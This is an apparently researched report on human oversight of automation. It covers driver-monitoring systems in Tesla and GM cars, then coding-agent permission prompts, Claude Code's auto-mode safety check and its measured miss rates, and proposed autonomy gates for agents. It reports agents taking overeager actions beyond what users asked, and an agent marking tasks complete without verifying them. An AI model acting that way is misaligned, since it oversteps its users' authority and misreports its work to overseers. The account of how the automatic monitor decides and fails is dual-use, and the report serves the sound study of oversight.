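These systems monitor the driver for signs of attention. Older ones use a torque sensor, which detects the slight turning force of a hand on the steering wheel, and newer ones use a camera pointed at the driver. If the system detects no sign of attention for too long, the car displays a reminder, then adds sounds and more urgent lights. If the driver still doesn't respond, the car slows down or stops, and the automation stays off for a while.

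*Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, a chapter of the Model Y owner's manual as of July 2026, describes Tesla's current sequence of warnings and penalties. A cabin camera monitors the driver, and a message appears if the driver repeatedly looks away from the road. If the camera can't see the driver's hands and arms clearly, the car periodically prompts the driver to turn the wheel slightly. A driver who ignores the escalating warnings loses the system for the rest of the drive, which Tesla calls a "strikeout". If the driver doesn't start steering, the car sounds a continuous chime, turns on its warning flashers and pulls over. Five strikeouts lead to a one-week suspension, and a strikeout is removed after 3.5 days without another.

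General Motors' Super Cruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel, but only on mapped roads that are separated from oncoming traffic. GMC, a General Motors brand, says the system monitors the driver's head position and eye gaze. Buick's *How to use Super Cruise* describes three alerts. A light bar on the steering wheel flashes green, then flashes red with beeps while the car begins to coast. Finally, a voice tells the driver to take over. If the driver doesn't, the car brakes to a stop and an adviser calls the car to check on the driver.

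| | Tesla Full Self-Driving (Supervised) | GM Super Cruise |
|---|---|---|
| Where it works | Any type of road | Mapped, divided roads |
| Main sign of attention | Cabin camera | Camera tracking head and eyes |
| If the driver ignores every warning | Pulls over | Stops in its lane |
| When the driver can use it again | Next drive, or after a week if this was the fifth strikeout | After switching the car off and on |

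Both sequences depend on noisy signals. GM's service bulletin *Super Cruise Unavailable Message* (2025) covers customer complaints that the camera could not recognise a face or that the green light began to flash a few seconds after the system came on.

### The Autopilot investigation and recall

Much of the public evidence on the effects of inadequate driver monitoring concerns Autopilot, an older Tesla system that combines adaptive cruise control with a lane-steering feature called Autosteer. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, began investigating Autopilot in 2021 after reports of Teslas hitting parked emergency vehicles.

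NHTSA closed the investigation on 25 April 2024. Its closing notice, *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), reports that 467 of the 956 crashes reviewed were relevant. Thirteen of those relevant crashes were fatal, killing 14 people.

| Type of crash | Number |
|---|---|
| Front of the car hit something that an attentive driver could have avoided or hit less hard | 211 |
| Car left the road on a wet or slippery surface | 145 |
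| Car left the road after the driver switched off Autosteer by accident | 111 |

In most of the other 489 crashes, NHTSA lacked data, blamed another vehicle or found that Autopilot was not fully in use. But 75 of the 489, including one fatal crash, involved a test version of Full Self-Driving, so the official total covers only Autopilot and not all of Tesla's driver assistance.

NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard in the 109 frontal crashes where investigators could determine this. The hazard was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them and for at least ten seconds in 19. At 60 miles per hour, a car travels about 134 metres in five seconds. The document also reports that in 82% of the 135 incidents with data on the driver's response, the driver didn't brake or braked less than a second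 before impact.

These percentages don't measure how often Autopilot users look away, because the sample mostly excludes drivers who noticed a hazard and braked in time. NHTSA also couldn't establish a reliable crash rate, because Tesla's cars mainly transmit data on crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and airbags deploy in only 18% of police-reported crashes. But NHTSA found that the drivers in the sample had met Tesla's criteria for attention, so a driver could satisfy the monitor and still miss a hazard in plain view.

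NHTSA attributed the problem to driver monitoring that was too weak for a system that did a lot of the driving. It also criticised the name "Autopilot" for inviting over-trust, and Autosteer for switching off when drivers adjusted the steering themselves. The other makers' systems it tested let drivers steer and then resumed, which gives drivers less reason to keep their hands off the wheel.

In December 2023, Tesla recalled all 2,031,220 US vehicles with Autopilot, accepting that its controls might not prevent misuse. The remedy was a software update meant to improve warnings and make it clearer which features were on. NHTSA closed its first investigation and, the same day, opened another into whether the update worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes in updated cars and notes that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it.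 The agency's tests with the cabin camera covered found no difference in when warnings began before and after the update, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024).

The opt-in is a stronger reason to doubt the update than the twenty crashes, because the drivers who most need stricter monitoring are probably the least likely to choose it. Nobody can say how many crashes there would have been without the update, so the twenty don't show that it failed. According to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), 2,007,492 cars, or about 99%, had received the remedy by January 2026. That figure doesn't measure whether drivers pay more attention. NHTSA doesn't appear to have published a conclusion to the second inquiry.

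In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a federal jury in Miami in August 2025 found Tesla one-third responsible and the driver two-thirds responsible for a fatal 2019 crash. The driver had been reaching for a dropped phone while using Autopilot. Tesla said it would appeal.

### How drivers learned the timing of reminders

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, worked with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's AgeLab to study how drivers respond to reminders over several weeks. *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (IIHS, 2024) summarises the results. Fourteen people who had never used partial automation drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month, covering just over 12,000 miles with Autopilot on. The car monitored them only through the torque sensor.

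Drivers triggered 3,858 warnings, or about one every three miles. Roughly half came while the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but apparently wasn't moving it enough. Drivers usually responded within about three seconds by nudging the wheel. Only 72 warnings escalated, and 16 of those ended with the driver locked out of the automation for the rest of the trip.

Between the first and fourth weeks, initial reminders per 1,000 miles rose by 26%, while escalations fell by 64%. The share of reminders that escalated therefore fell by about 71% (0.36/1.26 ≈ 0.29). From this record alone, the drivers appeared to have become much more responsive.

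The video, however, showed drivers increasingly looking away from the road, doing other things and taking both hands off the wheel during the reminders and in the ten seconds before and after them. They also took their hands off again sooner once a reminder ended. They had learned how long they could go without touching the wheel and what input the sensor required.

Suppose a reminder appears after 30 seconds without force on the wheel, and a driver repeatedly responds by looking up, nudging the wheel and returning to a phone three seconds later. The warnings never escalate, but the driver watches the road for only 3 of every 33 seconds, or 9% of the time. A camera that warns after five seconds of looking away would detect this, but the driver could then learn to look down for four seconds and up for one, which raises the share to only 20%. Limiting the total time spent looking away, for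 example to ten seconds in any 30, would prevent this pattern, though a driver can still face the road while thinking about something else.

The IIHS result is good evidence that escalations can fall because drivers comply with the sensor rather than because they pay more attention. It is weaker evidence about safety, since the video measures cover only the periods around reminders. IIHS also acknowledges that the effect on crashes is hard to estimate, because long lapses are more dangerous than short ones, but frequent short lapses leave little useful attention between them.

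The second study, *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024), followed 29 Boston-area drivers who each used a Volvo S90 for four weeks. Analysts coded video of highway driving for activities that occupied the eyes and hands, such as using a phone, eating or grooming. All three groups of drivers engaged in these activities more often with Volvo's Pilot Assist, which steers and controls speed, than without automation. In two groups, the odds of engaging in them also rose from the first half of the month to the second.

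The third group drove after Volvo had made the hands-on-wheel warnings more urgent, with a red icon and pulsing tones. From the start, its members were still distracted for more than 30% of the time they used Pilot Assist. But Reagan and colleagues had recruited this group for heavier highway driving and given it training that emphasised the system's benefits, so the result doesn't show that the stronger warnings failed.

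Growing trust probably explains part of the change over time. *Trust in automated vehicles* (Walker, Forster and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment by Beggiato and colleagues in which 15 people drove the same route ten times with adaptive cruise control. Trust rose steeply after the first drive and levelled off after the fifth. Drivers also tended to forget system limitations they had read about but never encountered. Walker and colleagues argue that experience should mean the range of situations a driver has seen, not the distance covered. Drivers using a phone see few of the situations they drive through, so distraction also slows the learning that might correct over-trust.

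### Giving control back to an inattentive driver

Releasing the steering at once would usually be the worst way for a car to respond to an inattentive driver. If the driver were reading a message, the car could drift out of its lane within seconds. Suppose instead that the car keeps steering, and that its automation needs the driver to intervene once every 10,000 miles. In ten seconds at 60 miles per hour, the car travels a sixth of a mile, so the chance that it will need the driver in that time is about 1 in 60,000. The danger from inattention builds up over many miles, so the car can keep steering while it tries to regain the driver's attention.

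This reasoning fails when the automation itself has a problem. Super Cruise uses the same flashing red light when a driver has ignored earlier alerts and when it can't handle the conditions, but when it can't handle the conditions, there may not be ten safe seconds left. The car also has to detect the problem. NHTSA (2026) is examining how well a Tesla system detects degraded camera visibility and how it warns the driver.

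Before it releases the steering, the car must detect that the driver has taken over. GM TechLink's *Updated Super Cruise Driver Escalation and Lane Change Features*, written for mechanics about 2021 and 2022 models, explains that the red alert ends when sensors detect hands on two zones of the wheel. A driver can also override the system with the pedals or by turning the wheel, but GM made overriding harder so that a pothole or an accidental bump wouldn't count as taking control.

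A driver who does not notice a change of control may have little time to react. In 55 of the Autopilot crashes that NHTSA analysed in detail, the driver seems to have turned the wheel enough to cancel Autosteer without realising it, while cruise control maintained the speed. In 43 of these, the crash came less than five seconds later. These were not lockouts, and the drivers had no warning to take over, so a lockout should be safer.

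Having hands on the wheel also doesn't prove that a driver is ready to take over. A driver startled by an alarm may grip the wheel before checking the next lane for cars. The 16 lockouts in the IIHS study are too few to show how safely people take over.

If the driver never responds, the car has to stop either in its lane or at the roadside. Stopping in the lane, as Super Cruise does, requires no further manoeuvre but leaves the car exposed to traffic from behind. Pulling over avoids that, though it may mean changing lanes with nobody supervising. Both are better for an unconscious driver than handing back the steering.

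How a lockout affects the rest of the trip depends on why the driver was inattentive. A driver who picked up a phone because the automation left them with little to do will probably pay more attention when driving by hand, as the Volvo drivers did. A driver who is falling asleep loses the lane-keeping that might have prevented a crash, so advice to stop and rest would be more useful than a lockout.

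A car can also lower its autonomy in smaller steps. Super Cruise cancels a lane change if it detects that the driver isn't paying attention, then tells the driver to take over. Tesla has asked European regulators to exempt it from this kind of restriction. *Article 39*, Tesla's evidence for the request, reports that only 2.5% of 513 million lane changes in North America came within seven seconds after an attention warning.

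That is still nearly 13 million lane changes. The percentage also depends on the monitor, since a more lenient one would issue fewer warnings and make the same drivers look more attentive. Tesla also reports lower collision rates with the system on than with manual driving, but acknowledges that it could not control for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation across its fleet.

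### Do lockouts deter inattention?

The argument for lockouts is that reminders are easy to dismiss, while losing the system for the rest of a long drive, or for a week, gives drivers a reason to avoid repeated warnings. Lockouts also take automation away only from drivers who have been inattentive.

The strength of the incentive depends on how soon the car clears strikeouts and how long a suspension lasts. Under Tesla's current rule, a driver who gets a strikeout every four days could have seven in four weeks without a suspension, because the car clears each one before the next. Notebookcheck reported an earlier rule that required seven clean days, under which the same driver would reach five strikeouts 16 days after the first. Suspensions were also once longer, lasting two weeks for the test version of Full Self-Driving in 2022, according to InsideEVs.

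The 64% fall in escalations is consistent with drivers avoiding penalties, but also with drivers simply finding the alarms irritating. One of the 14 Tesla drivers accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts, so losing the system for the rest of the trip evidently didn't deter that person. A suspension after five strikeouts might have been more effective, but it could not have affected anyone else in the study, because the other three drivers who were locked out had only four lockouts between them. It also would not have penalised drivers who kept answering reminders and then looking away again.

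Stricter enforcement could also make drivers less safe. Tesla doesn't count drivers switching the system off as improper use, which is sensible because the company wants drivers to take over when in doubt. But someone determined to text can switch the system off, text while steering by hand and switch it on again without risking a strikeout. A separate problem is that one person's strikeouts can suspend the system for an attentive driver who shares the car.

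A carmaker could test the effect of lockouts by using a software update to give randomly chosen cars different penalties. It would have to compare crashes and glances away from the road over whole drives, including time with the system off. A count of warnings or lockouts would miss drivers who had learned when warnings come and drivers who switched the system off to text.

Tesla has considered relaxing its driver monitoring. Rogelberg (2025) reported in *Elon Musk says Tesla owners will soon be able to text while driving* that the company's chief executive had said drivers could text while using the latest version of Full Self-Driving, depending on the surrounding traffic. Texting while driving is illegal in nearly every US state, and the July 2026 manual still tells drivers not to use handheld devices.

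A software update in June 2026 improved the system's tracking of drivers' eyes, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Rolls Out Smarter Driver Monitoring With FSD Update in 2026.14.6.7* (2026). Tests described in *Issue 412* of Tesletter, a newsletter for Tesla owners, suggested that the strictness of the monitoring now depends on the driving style the owner selects. In those tests, the system warned drivers quickly in the fastest style but allowed extended phone use in the standard one.

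Matching supervision to risk is reasonable in principle, but even with a calmer driving style, the driver still needs to notice hazards the car misses. Alexandra Mueller, who led the IIHS study of Tesla drivers, told Rogelberg that allowing drivers to text would invalidate existing safety assessments, which assume the driver is watching the road.

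## Permission prompts and automatic approval in coding agents

To fix a failing test, a coding agent might read a dozen files, edit two of them, install a package and delete a temporary folder. Many agents stop before the riskier steps and show the programmer a permission prompt, which displays the command and asks for approval. The agent is then at level 5 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, because it acts only if the programmer approves.

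Programmers can reduce the number of prompts with approval rules, which allow or forbid certain kinds of action in advance. They can also change the agent's permission mode, which sets how much it may do without asking. Anthropic, the company that makes the coding agent Claude Code, describes these modes among others in its documentation:

| Mode | What the agent may do without asking the user |
|---|---|
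| Manual | Read files, but not make most edits, run most shell commands or use the network |
| Accept edits | Also edit files and run common file commands in the working folder |
| Plan | Research the task and write a plan, but not edit code until the user approves it |
| Auto | Most actions, with a second AI model checking the riskier ones |
| Bypass permissions | Nearly everything, with no check |

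Users can change the mode with a keystroke during a session, so the agent's autonomy is adaptable. Approval rules apply on top of the mode, and a rule that forbids an action holds even in bypass mode. Rules that allow actions can permit more than the user realises. For example, allowing every Python command also allows whatever the Python program does.

### What changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code users turned on full automatic approval more often as they gained experience, but also interrupted the agent more often. Claude Code started in manual mode at the time. Among people with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran with full automatic approval. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Users with around 10 sessions stopped the agent while it was working in about 5% of turns (a turn is the stretch of work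 between the agent starting and stopping), compared with about 9% among more experienced users.

Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. New users check each action beforehand and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

The figures fit that account, but interruptions could also rise without anyone getting better at supervising. Suppose that everyone, whatever their experience, interrupts 1% of turns when approving each action and 21% when approving everything automatically. If 20% of turns have automatic approval, the overall interruption rate is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 21% = 5%. If 40% do, the rate is 9%. The switch to automatic approval probably explains less than this in practice, because 21% is a high interruption rate, but it must explain some of the rise.

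Many interruptions also have little to do with catching mistakes. In Anthropic's sample, users made 32% of interruptions to supply missing technical context or corrections, 17% because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because they already had enough help to continue alone.

Habituation is another possible reason for the growth in automatic approval. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. This is probably an underestimate, because people don't always notice their own lapses. One interviewee complained that clicking something every 10 seconds defeated the point of working faster.

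But the same survey suggests that people focus on the requests that matter. About 77% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 82% were more willing to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. An experienced user who approves everything may be supervising sensibly in a well-isolated test environment, but on a company's live database the same behavior may just be a sign of fatigue.

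Selection also affects Anthropic's comparison, which covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025 and was published on 18 February 2026. A user had to average about five sessions a day to reach 750 in those five months. Such heavy users may have wanted more automation from the start, and people who disliked supervising the agent may have left long before reaching 750 sessions.

Heavy users may also give the agent longer jobs. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 sessions and found that the agent took about five actions per prompt from novices and 12 per prompt from experts. If the turns in the earlier study grew in the same proportion, the share of actions interrupted would have fallen from 1% to 0.75%, even as the share of turns interrupted rose. This is only an illustration, because expertise at a task differs from experience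 with the tool. To separate the three explanations, researchers would need to follow the same users over time and record whether they interrupted before or after harmful actions.

### Approving commands and rejecting plans

In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the evidence for the change. Users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, which has no prompts.

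The 97% figure is weak evidence of carelessness, because most commands are safe. If one command in a hundred is dangerous, a perfect reviewer who looks only for danger will approve 99%. As with the insurance clerk, an acceptance rate can't show whether the person accepted the right things.

Plans differ from commands in ways that have little to do with attention. A user may reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach, and in Claude Code, rejecting a plan is also how the user asks for changes to it. Plans are also easier to judge. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, describes plans and previews of file changes as the most informative things agents show for approval. Most prompts in commercial products show only a single-line command.

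Uninformative prompts can do harm even when the user reads them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents and files, and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt did not make clear what the command would do to the files. Because these are all reports of trouble, they can't show how often automatic approval or unclear prompts cause it. But they suggest that paying more attention would not be enough if the user can't tell what a script will do.

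### The dangerous command that most testers approved

Anthropic's strongest evidence about attention to permission prompts comes from an experiment with a known right answer. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command that would not run even if approved. The testers knew that the vendor was evaluating them, but not on what. Only 143 (13.6%) refused. Auto mode's check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

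Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers refused 6 that the check allowed. The other figures in the table were calculated by subtraction.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together, the testers and the check would have caught 943 commands, only six more than the check alone. Testers refused 15% of the commands that the check blocked but just 5% of the 116 that it missed. If their mistakes had been independent of the check's, they would have caught about 16 of those 116 rather than six.

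Testers also refused dangerous commands less often later in a session, about 17% of the time early on but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This resembles the decline in monitoring in the flight-simulator experiments and is consistent with approval fatigue. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. The late figure includes only testers whose sessions had many prompts, and they may have approved commands more readily from the start.

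Fatigue can't be the main reason for the low detection rate, because about 83% of testers approved the command even early in the session. Sparing people later prompts might bring the detection rate back to 17%, which is still very low.

The test setting may have made people less careful than usual. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so a destructive command could not destroy their own work. A programmer asked to approve the deletion of their own files has more to lose and knows the files better. But knowing that someone was evaluating them may have made the testers more careful. The experiment is convincing evidence that people can overlook an obvious danger in a permission prompt, but 13.6% is a poor estimate of how often programmers notice such a danger in their own projects.

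Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, accepts that confirmation fatigue is real but stresses that the automatic check missed 11% of dangerous commands. The harm also depends on how many dangerous commands the agent attempts. The testers let through 910 dangerous commands and the check let through 116, so an agent in auto mode would have to attempt nearly eight times as many to do as much damage. Auto mode lets agents work for longer without stopping, which could lead to more attempts, but an eightfold increase for the same user seems unlikely.

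### How the automatic check decides

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that most actions go ahead without review by an AI model. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, run immediately. So do edits inside the project folder, because version control records each change for the programmer to review later. For riskier actions, an AI model reads the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations. It first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it flags an action, it evaluates that action again with step-by-step reasoning.

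Anthropic tested an early version on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions and on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Quick stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. Its reasoning still improves the check's ability to distinguish dangerous actions from safe ones, raising d′ from about 2.9 to 3.6. But with only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

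In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model had detected the danger but misclassified the action as authorised by the user. For instance, a request to clean up a proposed change doesn't clearly authorise the agent to overwrite the change's history. Users know what they meant, so they should be better than the model at judging whether they authorised an action. The hired testers had little chance to use this advantage because the command they saw was dangerous whatever the project required.

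Anthropic also drew the 52 cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so people had caught some of these actions themselves. An attentive programmer working on their own project may add more to the check than the six extra commands in the tester study suggest. Anthropic says the check is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action, and recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

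### Comparing sessions when users choose the mode

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real work from May and June 2026. Among sessions that its safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. An AI model graded how severe the harm was and how clearly the user had requested it.

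Users chose their own mode, so the difference may reflect the kind of work they were doing. A programmer about to change a live database has good reason to choose manual approval, and an error there will do more damage than one in a hobby project. Manual sessions could then contain more serious harm even if the person reviewed actions better than the automatic check would have. The data also came only from accounts that had opted in to data use, and their owners may not be typical users.

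Looking only at flagged sessions can also make two equally safe modes appear to differ. Suppose each mode has 10,000 sessions, 63 of which contain serious harm, and the safety system flags all the harmful ones. If it flags 1,000 manual sessions in total, harm appears in 6.3% of them. If it flags 2,600 auto sessions, perhaps because they are longer or contain more blocked attempts, harm appears in only 2.4% of them. These percentages match Anthropic's. To rule this out, Anthropic would need to report harm as a share of all sessions, and preferably assign the starting mode at random.

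### Returning to manual approval after repeated blocks

When the check blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to continue. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. Anthropic describes this as a safeguard against an agent that keeps trying to do something the user wouldn't want. It also helps when the check is wrong and the agent can't make progress.

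False alarms alone should seldom trigger the rule, because at a rate of 0.4%, twenty of them would take about 5,000 actions on average. But the limit of twenty is a total, so it applies equally to twenty blocks in 100 actions and twenty in 5,000, although the shorter session is much more worrying. A limit on the rate of blocks would distinguish the two sessions.

By the testers' figures, the fallback replaces a check that catches 89% of dangerous commands with a tired person who catches between 5% and 17%. This happens just after the agent has repeatedly attempted actions that the check classified as dangerous.

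A rare stop may get more attention than a routine prompt, because someone in auto mode hasn't just answered 50 requests and the stop itself signals that something unusual has happened. Such stops seem to be uncommon. Cursor, which makes another coding agent, reports that its automatic check blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews and that only about 7% of chats have any interruption.

The closest experimental evidence doesn't support this plausible reply. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group decided on all 18 actions. Another decided on ten, including all seven excessive ones, because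 an AI model had already allowed the other eight.

People who saw fewer prompts approved slightly more of the excessive actions, 46% compared with 40%. They spent longer on each prompt, about 12 seconds rather than 8, but the model had removed many of the easy decisions. They may also have assumed that the requests they saw had already been screened.

However, ten prompts in a few minutes is frequent, so the experiment doesn't show how people respond to one prompt a week. Approval also wasn't always a lapse. Most people in every group let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, perhaps because they welcomed the help.

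A third group in Yan's experiment wrote its own rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. Participants could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each, and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. They therefore still had to make most decisions during the day, and they approved 67% of the excessive actions they were asked about. Overall, the group blocked fewer excessive actions than either other group. Yan assigned some later recruits only to this group, so the comparison is less reliable than a fully random one, but it gives little reason to think that writing the rules makes people stricter.

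Even an attentive person may lack the information to decide well. Someone who returns after an hour doesn't know what the agent has been doing, and may not be able to tell from a single command why the check blocked the previous three. A summary of the blocked actions and the agent's current goal would help more than another prompt without context.

The fallback could also keep the automatic check running while requiring the person's approval. In the tester study, that combination would have stopped 943 dangerous commands, compared with 143 for the person alone. The person would need a way to overrule the check when it was wrong, but would have to do so explicitly.

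According to Claude Code Playbook's *Permission Modes*, a third-party guide, auto mode resumes and the count of blocks resets after the user manually approves an action. If so, one hasty approval can restore the autonomy that the blocks removed. When the agent runs without a user interface, nobody can approve actions, so Claude Code ends the process instead. Ending the process is inconvenient if the blocks were false alarms, but it doesn't rely on a person paying attention.

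### How often an agent should ask

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) treat the frequency of checks as a scheduling problem in *When Should Users Check?*, presented at the 2026 CHI conference on human-computer interaction. The paper concerns agents that carry out multi-step tasks, such as filling an online shopping cart. Checking every step wastes the user's time, but if the user checks only at the end, an early mistake can spoil everything after it.

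In an initial observational study, eight people supervised commercial agents. When a result was wrong, they usually reviewed the steps from the beginning, found the first mistake, explained how to correct it and had the agent redo the work from there. The model calculates how long this process is likely to take for each possible schedule of checks.

Suppose the user last confirmed that everything was right at step *i*, and the next check comes at step *j*. If each kind of work always takes the same time, the expected time to finish is

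*T*(*i*, *j*) = *c* + *P*(no error) × *V*(*j*) + Σ *P*(first error at *m*) × [*d* × (*m* − *i*) + *r* × (*j* − *m* + 1) + *V*(*m* − 1)]

Here *c* is the time for a check, *d* the time to inspect one step while looking for a mistake, and *r* the time for the agent to redo one step. The sum covers every step *m* between *i* and *j* at which the first error might occur. *V* is the expected time to finish from a given step if the system places all later checks as well as possible. The software calculates *V* for the last step first and works backwards. The formula leaves out the time for the agent's first attempt and for explaining corrections, because neither depends on the schedule.

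For example, the table gives the expected time in seconds for four fixed schedules on a ten-step task with *c* = 10 seconds, *d* = 5 and *r* = 10.

| When the user checks | Each step right 90% of the time | Each step right 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| After every step | 128 | 103 |
| After every two steps | 86 | 53 |
| After every five steps | 79 | 26 |
| Only at the end | 105 | 19 |

An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a ten-step task correctly only about 35% of the time, so a check halfway is worth the interruption. The check usually isn't worth it if the agent gets each step right 99% of the time.

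Zhou and colleagues tested their schedules with 48 people and a simulated agent that shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Compared with checking only at the end, intermediate checks cut the average time by 13.5%, from 265 to 229 seconds, and 81% of participants preferred them. They cut the time by about 29% when the mistake came early, but made the task about 4.5% longer when it came late.

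The participants didn't try a simpler alternative, such as one check halfway, so the experiment shows that intermediate checks can help but not that people need the model to place them. It also provides little evidence about fatigue, because sessions lasted about 15 minutes and six of the seven trials contained a mistake, which gave people good reason to keep looking.

The model assumes that users always notice an error when they check. The tester study shows that this assumption can be badly wrong, and even in Zhou and colleagues' preliminary study, participants missed an error in 5 of 40 trials. A schedule for permission prompts would need to account for users becoming less likely to notice errors as prompts accumulate. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated reviewers who tire in this way and found that asking about every action was less safe than asking about some, though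 Turan assumed the rate at which reviewers tired.

The model also accounts only for time. Redoing a step takes 10 seconds in the example, but an agent can't take back a sent email or restore a file that has no backup. Zhou and colleagues suggest compulsory checks before high-stakes actions, no matter how reliable the agent is. How often to check therefore depends on what the agent is about to do as well as how often it makes mistakes.

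### Whether supervising agents erodes the skills it needs

Approval fatigue should wear off after a rest. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that supervising agents also does slower, more lasting damage. They apply Bainbridge's argument about declining skills to the abilities a supervisor of agents needs, such as understanding the task and thinking critically about the agent's work. Newcomers may never acquire these abilities.

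Unlike Bainbridge's operators, a person supervising a coding agent is usually also trying to get their own work done, and careful checking slows that work down. Mitchell and colleagues add that developers commonly train AI models on human feedback, so careless approvals could teach future agents to behave in ways a careful supervisor would have rejected.

The argument is reasonable, but much of its evidence comes from other activities, such as writing essays with a chatbot. Those studies can show that people think less about a task when they have help, but not whether a programmer who has used agents for three years is worse at spotting a dangerous command. The fall from 17% to 5% among Anthropic's testers happened within single sessions, so it isn't evidence of lost skill either.

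In Anthropic's analysis of expertise, an AI model rated users' understanding of their task from the transcripts. Novices' sessions reached verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. Most of the improvement was between the novice and intermediate levels. If the relationship is causal, an expert who becomes somewhat rusty may lose little, while a beginner who never learns the subject loses a lot. However, the ratings depended partly on whether the user corrected the agent or the reverse, which may itself be related to how well the session went.

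Mitchell and colleagues recommend deliberate pauses that make supervisors think, displays that help them catch up with what the agent has done, rotation of supervisors to protect their attention, and continued practice of the underlying work. The pauses would have to be infrequent, or supervisors would click through them as they do with other prompts.

Automatic approval gives programmers one fewer chance to use their judgement, but clicking through routine prompts probably never gave them much practice at it. A programmer can correctly approve a command to run a test without knowing whether the code is right, and their expertise is most needed to find errors in finished code.

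## Granting AI agents autonomy on a record of reviewed work

A company that wants to stop reviewing all of a coding agent's work needs some reason to think the work is good enough, and the obvious one is the agent's record so far. An autonomy gate is a rule that sets the standard of evidence a machine must meet to gain or keep a level of autonomy. Researchers proposed several such schemes in October and November 2026. The hardest thing for any of them to measure is the rate of silent defects, which are errors in finished work that the available checks miss.

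### Five levels for coding agents

Khan and Kumar K S (2026), in *Soei*, propose five levels of autonomy, each with its own gate.

| Level | What the agent may do | What the person does | Main evidence required |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Propose code | Applies every change | None |
| L1 | Edit files | Approves each step | An accurate log of which edits succeeded |
| L2 | Edit and hand back finished work | Reviews only unverified or disputed work | A check or a flag for every claim of completion, and no leaked passwords |
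| L3 | Run several agents that build on each other's work | Audits samples | An exact record of what passed between agents, and checks behind at least 95% of completion claims |
| L4 | Merge and deploy code within a set policy | Sets the policy and reviews the log | Hidden tests that confirm the work, and a signed history for each product |

An agent earns a level of autonomy separately for each class of task. It loses that level automatically if a measure crosses its threshold in later tests or live use, for example because a new model version returns more unchecked work.

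Khan and Kumar K S built the record-keeping component and ran it on 45 sessions from one developer using one coding agent. The agent ended about 23% of its code-changing episodes without any check after the last edit (95% confidence interval 17% to 36%). It also marked 322 to-do items complete after editing, but only 136 (42%) had a check between the edit and the claim, far below the 95% proposed for L3.

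The prototype records whether a check ran but not whether it passed. If the agent edits a billing function, runs a test that fails and reports the job as done, the prototype counts the job as verified. Khan and Kumar K S put fixing this first on their list of improvements. They have not yet built the reference tasks for the higher gates or the software to enforce any gate, so promotion and demotion are still proposals.

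Even a working measure of unchecked work could reward the wrong behavior. Only 4.5% of the checks in these sessions were formal tests, and the most common check was running the changed code. An agent that ran its code after every edit would score very well regardless of what the code did.

### Authority that lapses when conditions change

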